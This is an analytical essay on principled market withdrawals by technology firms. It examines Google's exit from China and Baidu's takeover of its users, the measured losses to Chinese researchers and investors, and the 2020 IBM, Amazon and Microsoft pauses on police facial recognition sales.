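# What principled market withdrawals by technology firms have achieved

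## What counts as a principled withdrawal and how to judge its results

Technology companies sometimes give up business they could lawfully have kept because they judge it dangerous or wrong. Google stopped running a censored search engine in mainland China in 2010. IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and the Norwegian telephone company Telenor sold its Myanmar network in 2022, the year after the army seized power there. AI developers have begun to do the same. In September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership.

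Supporters of principled withdrawals hope to keep something harmful from a government or customer, and perhaps to set an example that other firms or lawmakers follow. Sceptics reply that a competitor will take the contract, so the firm loses money and nobody is any safer. It is hard to tell who is right in a given case, partly because firms leave for several reasons at once and partly because nobody can observe what would have happened had the firm stayed.

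### Definition and forms

A principled withdrawal is a firm's decision to stop serving a country, customer or use, mainly for stated security or ethical reasons, when it could lawfully have continued. The best-known form is leaving a country, which sets the firm against that country's government (the host government) and sometimes pleases or embarrasses the government of the country where the firm is based (the home government). A firm can also stay in a country and refuse one class of customer, as Amazon did in June 2020 when it placed a one-year moratorium on police use of its face-matching software. A moratorium is a suspension that the firm says it may lift later.

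IBM instead dropped a product for every buyer, and Telenor sold a unit. The narrowest form of withdrawal is removing a single feature while keeping the rest of the service running. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering new British users its strongest encryption for cloud storage, after the British government had reportedly demanded access to the data. It is doubtful that Apple could lawfully have kept the feature unchanged, so this is a borderline case under the definition. Such variety is typical of the industry. The digital rights organisation Access Now points out that a technology company can enter a market by opening in a new country, contracting with a new government or extending a service to new customers, and it can withdraw from each of these.

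The effect of a withdrawal depends on its form. When a firm drops a product, supply falls, at least until another firm fills the gap. When it sells a unit, the same masts, staff and customer records stay in use under a new owner, so the results depend on who that owner is.

Announcing a withdrawal is also different from completing one. The KSE Institute (2026), a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, counts 1,373 foreign companies that have suspended or ceased operations in Russia since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but only 565 that have completed a sale or liquidation.

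### Forced exits and mixed motives

A company has not withdrawn on principle if the host government seized its assets, if it was obeying a sanctions law, or if it closed a branch because the branch was losing money. *An integrated perspective on foreign ethical divestment*, by the management scholars Nyuur, Amankwah-Amoah and Osabutey, uses a slightly different definition. Its "foreign ethical divestment" covers any exit from a host market on moral grounds or in response to stakeholders' ethical concerns. It excludes seizures, because the firm has no choice, but includes some exits after prolonged losses, because these can also have an ethical side. The category therefore includes commercial exits that a stricter definition would reject, and it excludes IBM, which left a product line but not a country.

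In practice, legal obligation and choice are hard to separate. Telenor left Myanmar after the authorities asked it to install surveillance technology, which would have put it in conflict with European Union law. According to *Staying or Leaving Myanmar Part 2* (2022), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, the company could have sought an exemption from the sanctions but chose to leave to avoid complicity in abuses. That makes it a principled withdrawal, though legal pressure contributed. Sanctions alone may have less effect than one would expect. *Violent conflicts, institutional friction, and foreign divestment*, a study of 864 multinationals operating in Russia, found that Western sanctions had no direct effect on whether a firm left and mattered only in combination with other pressures.

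Commercial motives further complicate the question of which withdrawals count as principled. Almost two dozen foreign companies had left Myanmar or suspended business there by 2022, and Fulcrum's *Saying No to Businesses Financing the Junta* attributes this partly to low profits and partly to public campaigns. Google's decision in China followed both a hacking attack on its systems and a dispute over censorship, and IBM's facial recognition business was small. Nyuur and his co-authors treat mixed motives as normal, because companies deciding whether to divest tend to weigh commercial and ethical factors together.

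Firms' stated reasons for withdrawing are a poor guide to their real ones, because firms may claim more principle than they have, or less. Pajuste and Toniolo's *Corporate Response to the War in Ukraine* (2022) notes that JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs went on trading Russian debt after announcing that they would leave Russia, and that managers appealed to the interests of stakeholders both when they left and when they stayed. Mind the Gap's *Disengaging to avoid responsibility* describes companies that cite financial trouble when they close operations linked to human rights abuse, which helps them avoid paying for the damage.

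There are still two good reasons to define principled withdrawals by what firms say. Outsiders can check a firm's statements but not its motives, and if a withdrawal is to influence a rival or a parliament, it will be through the reason the firm gives publicly. The seller's motive also makes no difference to people under surveillance.

### Four results to look for

The most direct result of a withdrawal is less of the harmful activity, such as fewer people under surveillance or fewer censored pages. A withdrawal may also change the conduct of rivals, who stop selling the same thing or sell it on stricter terms. It may change government policy, either because the host government drops a demand or because the home government turns the firm's private rule into law. It may also change norms, the shared sense in an industry or profession of how a decent company behaves. Because norms are the hardest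 of these to measure, it is easy to claim an effect on them without good evidence.

The second and third results matter so much because when one firm holds back alone, its rivals remain free to go on. A common rule that binds every competitor at once removes this weakness, but it can take a long time to arrive. Bribery law gives an idea of how long the delay can be and how much business can be lost in the meantime, although in that case a government moved first. In 1977 the United States made it illegal for American firms to bribe foreign officials. Other rich countries signed a convention to the same effect only in 1997, and it came into force in 1999. Nyuur and colleagues cite an estimate that American firms lost $108 billion of business between 1994 and 1998 to foreign rivals that the American law did not bind.

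A better reputation for the firm does not count as an achievement of the withdrawal. The UN human rights office warns in *Business and Human Rights in Challenging Contexts* (2023) that leaving under public pressure may improve a company's standing without improving matters for people on the ground.

A hasty exit can hurt a firm's own users and staff. Responsible disengagement means leaving in a way that limits harm to them and to their data. In *Should we stay or should we exit?*, Thein, Grosman and colleagues (2024) used interviews and documents to study multinationals in Myanmar after the 2021 coup. Their conditions for a responsible exit include careful checks on the buyer, open communication with those affected, and protection and compensation for employees. They found that many firms left although no law required it, and that observers often judged the exits irresponsible because the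 assets went to unethical buyers or to the regime.

B4Ukraine, a coalition that campaigns for companies to leave Russia, complains in *Redefining 'Responsible Exit' in the Context of the Crime of Aggression* that firms use the harm of leaving as an excuse to stay, mostly without having studied that harm. B4Ukraine is a party to the dispute, but it is fair to raise the complaint with any company that says it is staying for its customers' sake.

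A withdrawal can be right even if it has no measurable result. A company may believe that it must not take part in torture even if leaving saves nobody, and IHRB regards it as an open question whether firms should base the decision to leave on their likely influence over a government.

### Three checks before giving credit

If a firm withdraws and a parliament bans the product a year later, how much credit the withdrawal deserves depends on what would have happened had the firm stayed. Nobody can observe that, so the evidence has to be indirect. The case for crediting the withdrawal is stronger if it came before the change, the people who made the change cite the withdrawal, and other causes do not explain the change equally well.

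The order of events is the easiest thing to establish but the weakest evidence of cause. The American bribery law preceded the international convention by twenty years, so many other things could have led to the convention. Order can also mislead because, as Thein and colleagues observe, multinationals sometimes leave a country in anticipation of sanctions. A firm that quits six months before a ban may be responding to the ban.

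A rival citing the withdrawal when it changes its own policy, or a legislator naming it in a committee report, is stronger evidence of influence than matching dates. But rivals have good reason to present a change as their own idea, so the absence of a citation does not rule out influence. Politicians may also mention a famous company to bolster a decision they have already made. The strongest citations are therefore in records that predate the outcome, such as drafts and minutes.

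Most claims about what a withdrawal achieved weaken once other causes are considered. The political scientists Rachel Wellhausen and Boliang Zhu compared ownership records for foreign companies in Russia before the 2022 invasion with records from 18 months later. Penn State's *Zhu Publishes Article in APSR* reports that about a third had changed owners or become inactive. But about a quarter of such firms had closed or changed hands in the year before the invasion, so ordinary turnover could account for much of the total.

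### Replacement

The sceptics' objection, that somebody else will supply the customer, can be put as arithmetic. Say a firm withdraws q units of supply, each of which did harm h. Other suppliers, or the customer itself, make up a share r of that supply. This share is the replacement rate. Each replacement unit does harm h', which may differ from h. Before the withdrawal the harm was qh. Afterwards it is qrh'. The change is the difference:

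change in harm = q(rh' − h)

In an example with q = 100, h = 1 and r = 0.9, rivals replace nine-tenths of what the firm withdrew. If the replacements are as harmful as the original (h' = 1), the change in harm is 100 × (0.9 − 1) = −10. If each replacement unit does a fifth more harm (h' = 1.2), the change is 100 × (1.08 − 1) = +8, so harm rises even though less of the product is in use. The table gives the change for other values, with q = 100 and h = 1 throughout.

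| Replacement rate r | h' = 1 | h' = 1.2 | h' = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −50 | −40 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −10 | +8 | +80 |
| 1.0 | 0 | +20 | +100 |

A withdrawal breaks even when h'/h = 1/r. If rivals replace half the supply, they must be twice as harmful per unit to cancel the benefit. If they replace nine-tenths, they need to be only 11% more harmful per unit. When replacement is nearly complete, as it usually is when a firm sells a working unit, the result therefore depends almost entirely on how the successor behaves. IHRB raised this worry about Myanmar, where it expected less scrupulous companies to take over from Telenor and the French oil company Total. In early 2022 that was a forecast, not based on any measurement of h'.

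Estimates of r are scarce, but research on supply chains offers a rough guide. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (2021) uses a supplier's share of its industry's market to build an index of how replaceable it is. The index assumes that, in the short term, competitors can cover for a small supplier by producing slightly more but cannot cover for a large one. This assumption suits factories better than software, which a rival can easily copy for a new customer, but it may also hold where know-how is scarce. A customer that can replace a fifth of the supply in the first month may have replaced nearly all of it three years later, so any figure for r needs to state how long after the withdrawal it applies.

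Most technology does good as well as harm, so h has to be a net figure, and withdrawing a service that was useful on balance makes people worse off. h should also describe how the firm would have behaved had it stayed. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, leaving a relationship, from voice, staying in it and pressing for change. Under the UN and OECD standards that Mind the Gap summarises, a company should first try its leverage on a business partner and consider leaving if that fails. If pressure from inside would have made the product less harmful, the withdrawal achieved less than the formula suggests with today's h. The formula also covers only the direct effect on harm. A loss of 8 units might be worth accepting for a law that removes thousands, provided that the law passes the three checks.

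### Why the known cases are not a fair sample

Firms leave a market most readily when they have little to lose there. Balyuk and Fedyk (2023), in *Divesting under Pressure*, found that American companies with a larger share of their operations in Russia were more likely to stay after the invasion of Ukraine, while less exposed companies were more likely to withdraw or suspend business. Pajuste and Toniolo found that, among the large listed companies in the American S&P 500 and European STOXX 600 indices, those that announced such steps quickly had little revenue in Russia. By late November 2022, fewer than 9% of 1,404 companies from the EU and the G7 countries had divested even one Russian subsidiary, according to the University of St.Gallen (2023).

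Firms are also more likely to leave when campaigners can put pressure on them. IHRB recalls that anti-apartheid activists targeted consumer brands such as Polaroid and Barclays more than the makers of generators for South Africa's infrastructure. The pressure on a firm also depends on its home country. The FREE Network (2024), a group of economic research institutes, reports no sign of withdrawal from Russia among companies based in countries such as China, India and Iran, which imposed no sanctions. Pajuste and Toniolo collected Twitter posts from the first 60 days of the war in Ukraine and found that the more widely a boycott campaign against a firm spread, the more likely the firm was to announce its withdrawal. The campaigns concentrated on the biggest companies, although the smaller ones in the sample had on average more business in Russia.

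Wellhausen and Zhu's ownership records only partly support this account. Companies in consumer industries were more likely to leave Russia, but companies named on public lists shaming those that stayed were less likely to leave than unlisted companies. The other study measured announcements rather than changes of ownership, and publicity may do more to prompt announcements.

The resulting bias can make withdrawals look either less or more effective than they are. A firm that loses little money by leaving often had a small share of the market, which makes it easy to replace, so the known cases may understate what a dominant supplier could achieve by leaving. A firm that campaigners can influence is usually famous, and its departure gets more attention from rivals and legislators than an obscure company's would, so the same cases may overstate the effect on policy and norms. The record also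 leaves out companies that decline a contract without announcing it and companies that win a concession by threatening to leave and so never withdraw.

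## Who took over the users: Google search in China

Among these withdrawals, replacement is easiest to measure for Google's departure from mainland China, because Google and the Chinese company Baidu had almost the whole search market and research firms published their shares every quarter. Economists have since used the departure as a natural experiment, an outside shock that affects some people and not others, to estimate what Chinese researchers, inventors and investors lost.

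### From google.cn to the full block

Google had offered search in Chinese from abroad since 2000, but the Great Firewall, the Chinese authorities' system for filtering foreign websites, often made it slow or unreachable. In January 2006 the company opened google.cn, which ran on servers in China and left out results that the government considered subversive or pornographic. Google argued that a censored search engine would still give people in China more information than they would otherwise have. It told users when it had removed results, and it kept its email and blogging services out of the country. In her testimony to a US congressional commission, *China’s Information Control Practices and the Implications for the United States*, the business journalist Rebecca Fannin (2010) explains that Google did not want to have to hand over users' identities, as Yahoo had done with two critics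 of the government.

In mid-December 2009 Google detected a break-in from China. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), a blog post of 12 January, reported that the intruders had stolen intellectual property, targeted at least twenty other large companies, and mainly wanted to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They seemed to have reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and account details but no messages. Google also found that outsiders had been routinely reading the mail of dozens of human rights advocates in China, the United States and Europe, probably after planting malicious software on their computers or tricking them out of their passwords. The company also said that Beijing had tightened its limits on online speech over the past year, and announced that it would stop censoring google.cn. The two grievances, spying and censorship, are only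 loosely connected. Spying on Gmail did not make censored search any worse than it had been in 2006, but it did change Google's view of the government it was censoring for.

Google's talks with Beijing failed because officials insisted that self-censorship was a legal requirement. In March 2010, Google began sending visitors from google.cn to its Hong Kong site, which offered uncensored results in the simplified characters that mainland readers use (Google, 2010). The withdrawal was partial, because Google kept its research staff and a sales team in China.

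The automatic redirect lasted three months. PBS reported that officials told Google the redirect was unacceptable and that the company would lose its operating licence if it continued. At the end of June Google turned google.cn into a page with a link to the Hong Kong site, so users had to make one extra click. The regulators then renewed the licence. In return, Google's local operating company promised to obey Chinese law and provide no "lawbreaking content" (Tran, 2010, *China confirms it renewed Google operating license*).

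For the next four years mainland users could reach the Hong Kong site, though the firewall slowed it down and cut off searches for sensitive words. In March 2014 Google began to encrypt searches from China by default, which hid the search terms from the filter. Around 1 June, days before the 25th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings, the authorities blocked all of Google's services, and they have never lifted the block. *Google disrupted prior to Tiananmen Anniversary*, a report by GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, lists search, Gmail, translation and every national version of the site as blocked. The block affected about nine in ten users, according to the Benton Institute's *China Escalating Attack on Google*, and Google's traffic from China fell by half, according to its own records.

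Google later tried to return to China. In August 2018 the news site The Intercept revealed Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine. Google would have offered it first as an Android app, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google has abandoned Project Dragonfly, the censored search engine for China* (2019). TechNode (2019) reported that users would have had to verify their real names. Hundreds of Google employees protested. Google shelved the project in December 2018, according to City A.M.'s *Google terminates Project Dragonfly, its censored search engine for China*, and in July 2019 a Google vice president, Karan Bhatia, told a Senate committee that the company had terminated it. BuzzFeed News noted that he did not rule out other tools for China.

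Google also abandoned a parallel plan to sell cloud computing in China through local partners. Bloomberg reported in 2020 that Google had paused the Chinese part of the project, called Isolated Region, in January 2019 and dropped the rest in May 2020, partly because of tension between governments. Google said it made the decision because it had better alternatives.

These attempts weaken the idea that Google had settled the matter on principle in 2010. They also show that the conditions for entry had become stricter. Dragonfly would have hidden results, as google.cn did in 2006, and would also have tied each search to a named person.

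### How much of Google's share Baidu took

The quarterly figures from Analysys International, a Beijing research firm, are the usual evidence that Baidu replaced Google. AFP's *Google loses out in Chinese search engine market* (2010) and McDonald's *Google profile in China shrinking* (2011) reported them as they came out. The figures for late 2009, which seem to belong to the same series, come from *China's Information Control Practices and the Implications for the United States* (2010), testimony by MacKinnon, a researcher on Chinese censorship, to the commission that also heard Fannin.

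| Period | Google | Baidu | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2009 | 35.6% | 58.4% | MacKinnon |
| First quarter of 2010 | 30.9% | 64% | MacKinnon, AFP |
| Second quarter of 2010 | 24.2% | 70% | AFP |
| Fourth quarter of 2010 | 19.6% | 75% | McDonald |

In a year Google lost 16 percentage points of market share and Baidu gained 16.6, which taken at face value is a replacement rate of about 1. Almost a third of Google's loss came in the first quarter, although google.cn kept running until nearly the end of it, so the January announcement alone was enough to drive business away. Google's share then fell to 5% in 2012 and 1.7% in 2013, according to Analysys figures reported in *Panda Games* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2017), so Baidu had won the market before the authorities imposed the full block.

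The table's evidence that Google's users switched to other search engines is weaker than it looks, because market shares always add up to 100%. If half of Google's users had stopped searching altogether, Baidu's share would still have risen.

The figures also appear to be shares of revenue, although McDonald calls them shares of search traffic. The AFP report values the market at 2.67 billion yuan for the second quarter, and Fannin describes Google's similar figure for late 2009 as a share of search revenues. Advertisers can leave faster or slower than users. McDonald quotes a Citigroup analyst whose traffic data, from other researchers, showed a steeper fall for Google, to 11% in the last quarter of 2010, with Baidu at 84%.

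StatCounter, a web analytics company, puts Google's starting share much higher, at 40.1% at the end of 2009 against 58.5% for Baidu. It counts the visits that search engines send to websites carrying its tracking code. These sites are spread around the world, so the sample probably leans towards people who read foreign pages, who were Google's natural users. MacKinnon describes Google as the choice of China's white-collar, cosmopolitan class and Baidu as more popular with the young and the wider public. Traffic is a better measure than revenue of how many people saw censored results, but all the sources show the same direction of change.

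Baidu's gain also came partly from people who had never used Google. The search market was 48% larger in the second quarter of 2010 than a year earlier. If Google's share at that earlier time was about 30%, its Chinese revenue would have grown by almost a fifth even as its share fell to 24.2%. Google told McDonald that its revenue in China had risen year on year. MacKinnon cites analysts who expected most of Baidu's future growth to come from new internet users, and advertising staff in Beijing and Shanghai who found Google's existing users loyal. By leaving, Google mainly lost the chance to win the next hundred million users.

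Human Rights Watch in 2006 and the OpenNet Initiative in 2008 ran test searches and found that Baidu censored substantially more than google.cn did. Baidu also mixed paid links with ordinary results. Each replacement unit in the replacement formula was therefore more harmful than the original, and the change was bad for those who switched to Baidu.

Many users stayed with Google, however. The company no longer removed results, but the firewall cut off whole searches. MacKinnon tells of a Chinese engineer who needed special software to look up a computer fault on Google, because his technical terms contained characters that also appear in the names of national leaders. Google's results solved his problem, while Baidu's were mostly advertisements and outdated pages. She saw one gain in the broken connections, which made the state's censorship plain to users. Most had hardly noticed when google.cn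 quietly left results out.

At the end of 2010 Google still had more than half the share it had held a year earlier, so the benefit of uncensored results to the users who stayed could conceivably have outweighed the harm to those who moved to Baidu. By 2013 Google's share was below 2%, and it is very hard to believe that the benefit still outweighed the harm.

### What people in China lost

Baidu was a poor substitute for Google for finding foreign information. It ranked Chinese-language pages first. The online appendix to *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* gives the example of a search for a US patent number. Google found pages about the patent, while Baidu treated the number as a parcel tracking code on one attempt and as an amount of foreign currency on another.

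Most studies of the loss use a method called difference-in-differences. It compares how an outcome changed for people exposed to the shock with how it changed for similar people who escaped it:

effect = (exposed after ÷ exposed before) ÷ (unexposed after ÷ unexposed before) − 1

The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a worldwide recession. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.

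*Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation* (Hussinger and Palladini, 2024) compares 1,141 academic economists at mainland universities with 1,004 in Hong Kong and Taiwan. It counts their English-language journal articles from 2007 to 2017, dividing the credit for each among its co-authors. After 2010, the year Google withdrew, mainland economists' output fell by 27%, while the comparison group's did not change. Citations fell by 44% on the mainland and 25% elsewhere, a relative loss of about 25% for the mainland (0.56 ÷ 0.75 − 1). A fuller model that allows for differences between individual economists and between years puts the losses at 28% for publications and 30% for citations, or about 0.08 articles and two citations per economist per year.

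Access to information seems a plausible cause, because economists with foreign co-authors lost less, 20% of their publications and 22% of their citations. The quarter of authors with the best citation records lost the most, nearly 40% of both.

The timing of the fall calls for caution, because it was already visible in 2011 and economics articles usually spend a long time under review. Hussinger and Palladini suggest that authors were late in finishing revisions. They also found no effect among economists who had published in the leading journals, which they attribute to slower review there. That group was small, with about 300 observations, and all its members had foreign co-authors. Still, the same pattern would appear if something else had happened around 2010 to mainland economists who wrote for less prestigious journals.

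Studies of companies allow a tighter comparison, between firms inside China that depended on Google to different degrees. In *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, Kong, Lin and colleagues compared firms that had cited foreign patents before the exit with firms that had not. They found a large and lasting fall in the number and quality of the first group's patents, and those firms also cited fewer foreign patents afterwards. In a check that moved the assumed date of the shock to 2012, they estimated roughly 29% fewer patents and 38% fewer citations. Independent inventors who had drawn on foreign patents became about four percentage points less likely to file a successful patent application in a given year.

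In *Shadow of the great firewall*, Zheng and Wang (2020) used the 2014 block instead. They matched patents that inventors in China filed in the United States with similar ones from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. After the block, Chinese inventors drew on a narrower range of knowledge, and their patents lost economic value. Inventors with large networks of collaborators were less affected, which fits the finding about economists with foreign co-authors.

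When Google withdrew, investors lost a way to check what companies told them. *Internet searching and stock price crash risk* (Xu, Xuan and Zheng, 2021) compared Chinese companies that people had often looked up on Google with other Chinese companies. For the often-searched companies, the risk of a sudden collapse in the share price rose by 19%, and shares reacted 36% more strongly to negative posts online.

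To see how the companies used their new freedom, Wang, Yu and Zhang collected 11,865 compulsory announcements by 633 listed firms between 2007 and 2014, about a third of them on foreign deals. They scored the tone of each by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive ones and dividing by the length. After the exit, announcements about foreign deals became more positive than those about domestic ones, by 13.7% of the average score. The change did not appear at firms with foreign institutional shareholders, who could find out about the deals for themselves. Where the tone improved most, insiders sold more shares and at better prices. Google's exit therefore also harmed small shareholders with no connection to the dispute over censorship.

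*Information accessibility and export quality* (Li, Ding and Jia, 2024) also reports that the quality of Chinese exports declined. So many outcomes have been blamed on one event that some of the results may be coincidences or reflect other changes in China around 2010. Separate studies found that foreign shareholders and foreign co-authors reduced the harm, which is the best reason to think that most of the effect is real.

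### Google's choice and the state's block

The studies give different dates for the shock. *Panda Games* describes a total ban on Google search from 30 March 2010. Hussinger and Palladini also chose 2010, because general search was the service that mattered to scholars at the time, though they accept that maps, music and other products survived for longer. Zheng and Wang chose 2014, because earlier interruptions had been temporary and users did not lose everything until then.

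Reports from the time fit Zheng and Wang's account of the facts better. The outage of 30 March 2010 ended the same day, and a Google spokesman told Guynn (*Google now blames China for search engine outage*, 2010) that traffic was back to normal. In April 2011 McDonald described the Hong Kong site as reachable but slow, and it was still China's second most popular search service. *China blocks Google sites ahead of Tiananmen anniversary* (2014) reported that the overseas versions had stayed accessible until that week.

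Google's search service in China therefore got worse in 2010. It became slower, less reliable and harder to find, and it lost partners such as the portal Sina, which dropped its search box. This does not invalidate the studies that start in 2010, since many people did stop using Google then, but it means they measured the effect of worse access rather than a complete loss of access. A 28% fall in output looks large for a service that economists could still open with some effort, and the true effect of the exit may be smaller.

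Google and the Chinese state share responsibility for the losses measured from 2010. Google chose to close google.cn, and the state then interfered with the Hong Kong site, stopped the redirect and finally blocked all of Google's services. The firewall could harm Google's search only once Google had moved outside it. No study separates the effects of the two decisions, and it is hard to see how one could. Google knew the risk and wrote in March 2010 that the government could block its services at any time.

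The Chinese government blocked Google in 2014, and its dispute with the company was not the only reason. The Taipei Times (2014) reported that the authorities also blocked the South Korean messaging services Line and Kakao Talk that summer, and raided Microsoft's offices in four cities. But Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which still censored its results, stayed available. If Google had kept censoring, it would probably have stayed available too, on whatever terms Beijing then set. GreatFire blames Google for a further share of the loss, because it thinks the company could have got round the block, for instance by routing traffic through other companies' networks or building evasion tools into its Chrome browser, but chose not to.

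### The claim that Google was losing anyway

Three days after the announcement, Fannin argued in *Forbes* that it was easy for Google to give up a battle it had already lost. Baidu led Google 64% to 31%. It had been first with mobile search and discussion boards, and had built a network of advertising resellers in 200 cities. Kai-Fu Lee, the head of Google China, had resigned in September 2009, and other staff had followed him.

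Google also had little revenue at stake in China. Tran reported estimates that the country would bring in $250 million to $600 million of Google's projected $28 billion revenue for 2010, or about 1% to 2%. The companies that left Russia after 2022 likewise tended to be those with the least business there.

But Fannin's own figures also show Google's share doubling, from 15% in mid-2006 to around a third at the end of 2009. Few companies abandon a growing business in the largest internet market in the world. If Google had left only for commercial reasons, it could have scaled back google.cn quietly, without accusing anyone in China of hacking or putting its map service and advertising partners at risk. The later Dragonfly and cloud projects suggest that it still valued the market. Commercial weakness probably made the decision easier, but it doesn't explain the timing or the public confrontation.

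The decision looks more expensive in hindsight. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that usually favours open markets for American technology companies, estimated in congressional testimony that Google lost $32.5 billion in search revenue between 2013 and 2019. That is about $4.6 billion a year, more than ten times what Analysys estimated Google earned in China in 2010. ITIF derived the figure from market-share comparisons, so it depends on whether Google would have kept a good part of the market while Beijing was putting pressure on foreign internet companies.

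ITIF's *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (2026) argues that Chinese firms take whatever American firms give up, and notes that in 2023 US companies sold Chinese customers $441 billion of what they produced in China. Baidu's rise supports that argument on revenue. The argument is less useful on censorship, where the question is what a foreign company must do to stay.

### Beijing, rivals and Washington

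The Chinese government conceded almost nothing. It renewed Google's licence when the company no longer ran a search engine in the country, and it went on to block more foreign services than before. Within a year or so of the January announcement, the state-run *People's Daily* had launched a search engine, which MacKinnon reports was heavily censored, and the state news agency Xinhua had launched another with China Mobile.

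Google may have had more influence on Chinese search before it left. Index on Censorship, a free-speech organisation, said in January 2010 that Google's practice of telling users about removed results had already changed how other search engines in China operated. If so, this practice led to a small improvement that leaving China did not.

Microsoft stayed in China, promising to work for change through engagement. MacKinnon doubted in 2010 that a company with so small a share of the market could achieve much, and Chinese censorship law has only tightened since. In 2023 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, compared search platforms in China and found that Bing's rules on political topics were broader than Baidu's and affected more results. Google, too, might not have remained the milder censor it was in 2008 if it had stayed.

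On 24 March 2010, two days after Google's redirect, GoDaddy, an American seller of internet addresses, told a congressional commission that it would stop registering new addresses ending in .cn. It cited a Chinese rule from the previous December that required it to collect photographs and identity documents from buyers. Although GoDaddy looked like the first company to follow Google, the new rule is enough to explain its decision, and a competitor, Network Solutions, had stopped selling .cn addresses before Google announced anything. Google's example may have encouraged GoDaddy to speak publicly.

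The larger exits came much later. LinkedIn, the professional network that Microsoft bought in 2016, entered China in 2014 with a censored version. It closed that version in 2021, citing a harder operating environment and stricter compliance demands, and in 2023 it shut down the jobs app that had replaced it. Yahoo withdrew its remaining services in November 2021, on the day China's new personal data law took effect. Both companies left more than a decade after Google and gave their own reasons, so there is little reason to credit Google for their exits. LinkedIn's seven years in China suggest how a longer stay might have gone for Google.

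Google's exit also did not lead the industry to a shared position. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo had founded the Global Network Initiative in 2008, before the exit, with human rights groups, investors and academics to protect free expression and privacy online. MacKinnon, who sat on its board, observed that Google followed the initiative's principles by moving to Hong Kong, while Microsoft stayed in China and remained a member. The principles allowed both choices, so they did not give companies a common rule on whether to leave. Facebook did not become a full member until 2013.

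Google's announcement had a quick but mostly rhetorical effect in Washington. Nine days later, on 21 January 2010, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton gave a speech on internet freedom. She called on Beijing to investigate the intrusions and said she hoped that refusing to support political censorship would become a trademark of American technology companies. She cited Google directly, but the State Department had been preparing the speech before the announcement. Google therefore gave the speech its best example and much of its audience, but probably did not shape its policy.

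Congress never passed the Global Online Freedom Act, a bill to restrict what American companies could do for censoring governments. The bill first appeared in 2006, and its sponsor reintroduced it several times, before and after Google's exit. The government also did not restrain American investors in Baidu. The company had raised much of its early capital in the United States, traded on the Nasdaq, and had two Americans among its five directors in 2010. American shareholders were therefore earning money from the company that took over Google's users.

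Google's clearest influence on other companies may have been on whether they disclosed attacks by foreign states, a matter unrelated to search. Businesses usually kept quiet about such attacks, and Google itself called its decision to share the details unusual. Adobe disclosed an attack on the same day, and Juniper Networks and Rackspace soon confirmed that they had been among the targets. Most of the other companies on Google's list never came forward. Three years later *The New York Times* published a detailed account of how Chinese hackers had broken into its systems, and other American newspapers followed within days. By then American securities regulators had issued guidance on disclosing such attacks, and security firms had begun to build their reputations by exposing them. Google took a risk by going first, but these other developments also contributed to the habit of disclosure that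 followed.

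## Whether competitors followed: facial recognition for police

No large rival followed Google out of China for more than a decade. In June 2020, by contrast, three of the largest American technology companies stopped or ruled out selling facial recognition to police within four days of each other. This is the best-known case of competitors seeming to copy a principled withdrawal, but the companies that most police forces bought from kept selling it.

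Police mostly use facial recognition software to identify people in photographs. It converts a face into a set of numbers, compares them with those for faces in a database of mugshots, driving licence photos or pictures from the web, and lists the closest matches.

### Three promises in four days

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, and protests spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five Democrats in Congress who had just introduced a police reform bill. In the letter, IBM (2020) announced that it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software. It opposed the use of any company's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and called for a national dialogue on whether police should use facial recognition.

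Two days later, Amazon published *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. The statement suspended police use of the face recognition in Rekognition, Amazon's cloud service for analysing images. Amazon hoped the year would give Congress time to write rules. Organisations such as Thorn, which fights child sexual exploitation, could still use the service to find trafficking victims and missing children.

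On 11 June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised not to sell facial recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law on it "grounded in human rights". The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020) reported that Microsoft had no such customers at the time, so it was giving up only future sales.

| Firm | Who could no longer buy | For how long | What the promise left open |
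|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Everyone, for "general purpose" products | No end date | Custom systems |
| Amazon | Police | One year | Federal agencies, perhaps including immigration enforcement |
| Microsoft | US police departments | Until a national law | Federal agencies, foreign police |

The companies' announcements left large gaps. AI Business, a trade publication, asked IBM what "general purpose" meant and whether it would still build custom systems for police, and got no answer. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* cited a report that IBM would keep supporting existing clients. Amazon had pitched Rekognition to the FBI and to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), but its statement mentioned only "police". Federal officials saw little reason to worry. According to Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market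 carries on despite splashy announcements*, the head of biometric technology at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said the department also had missions outside law enforcement, such as national security.

### Did the three copy each other?

The evidence of imitation is strongest for Microsoft. Bekker (2020) reported that week, in *Under Pressure, Microsoft Steps Further From Facial Recognition for Police*, that critics were publicly pressing Microsoft to follow IBM and Amazon. Smith praised both companies in his announcement. But Microsoft gave up little by copying them. Smith had been asking for a national law for two years, and in 2019 the company said it had refused to supply facial recognition for a California force's body cameras and cars.

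The only evidence that Amazon acted because of IBM is the order of events. Pisani (2020), in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*, noted that the company did not say why it acted when it did. Amazon's statement mentioned Congress but not IBM. IBM's letter may have determined the timing, but the protests and the new bill could have done so on their own.

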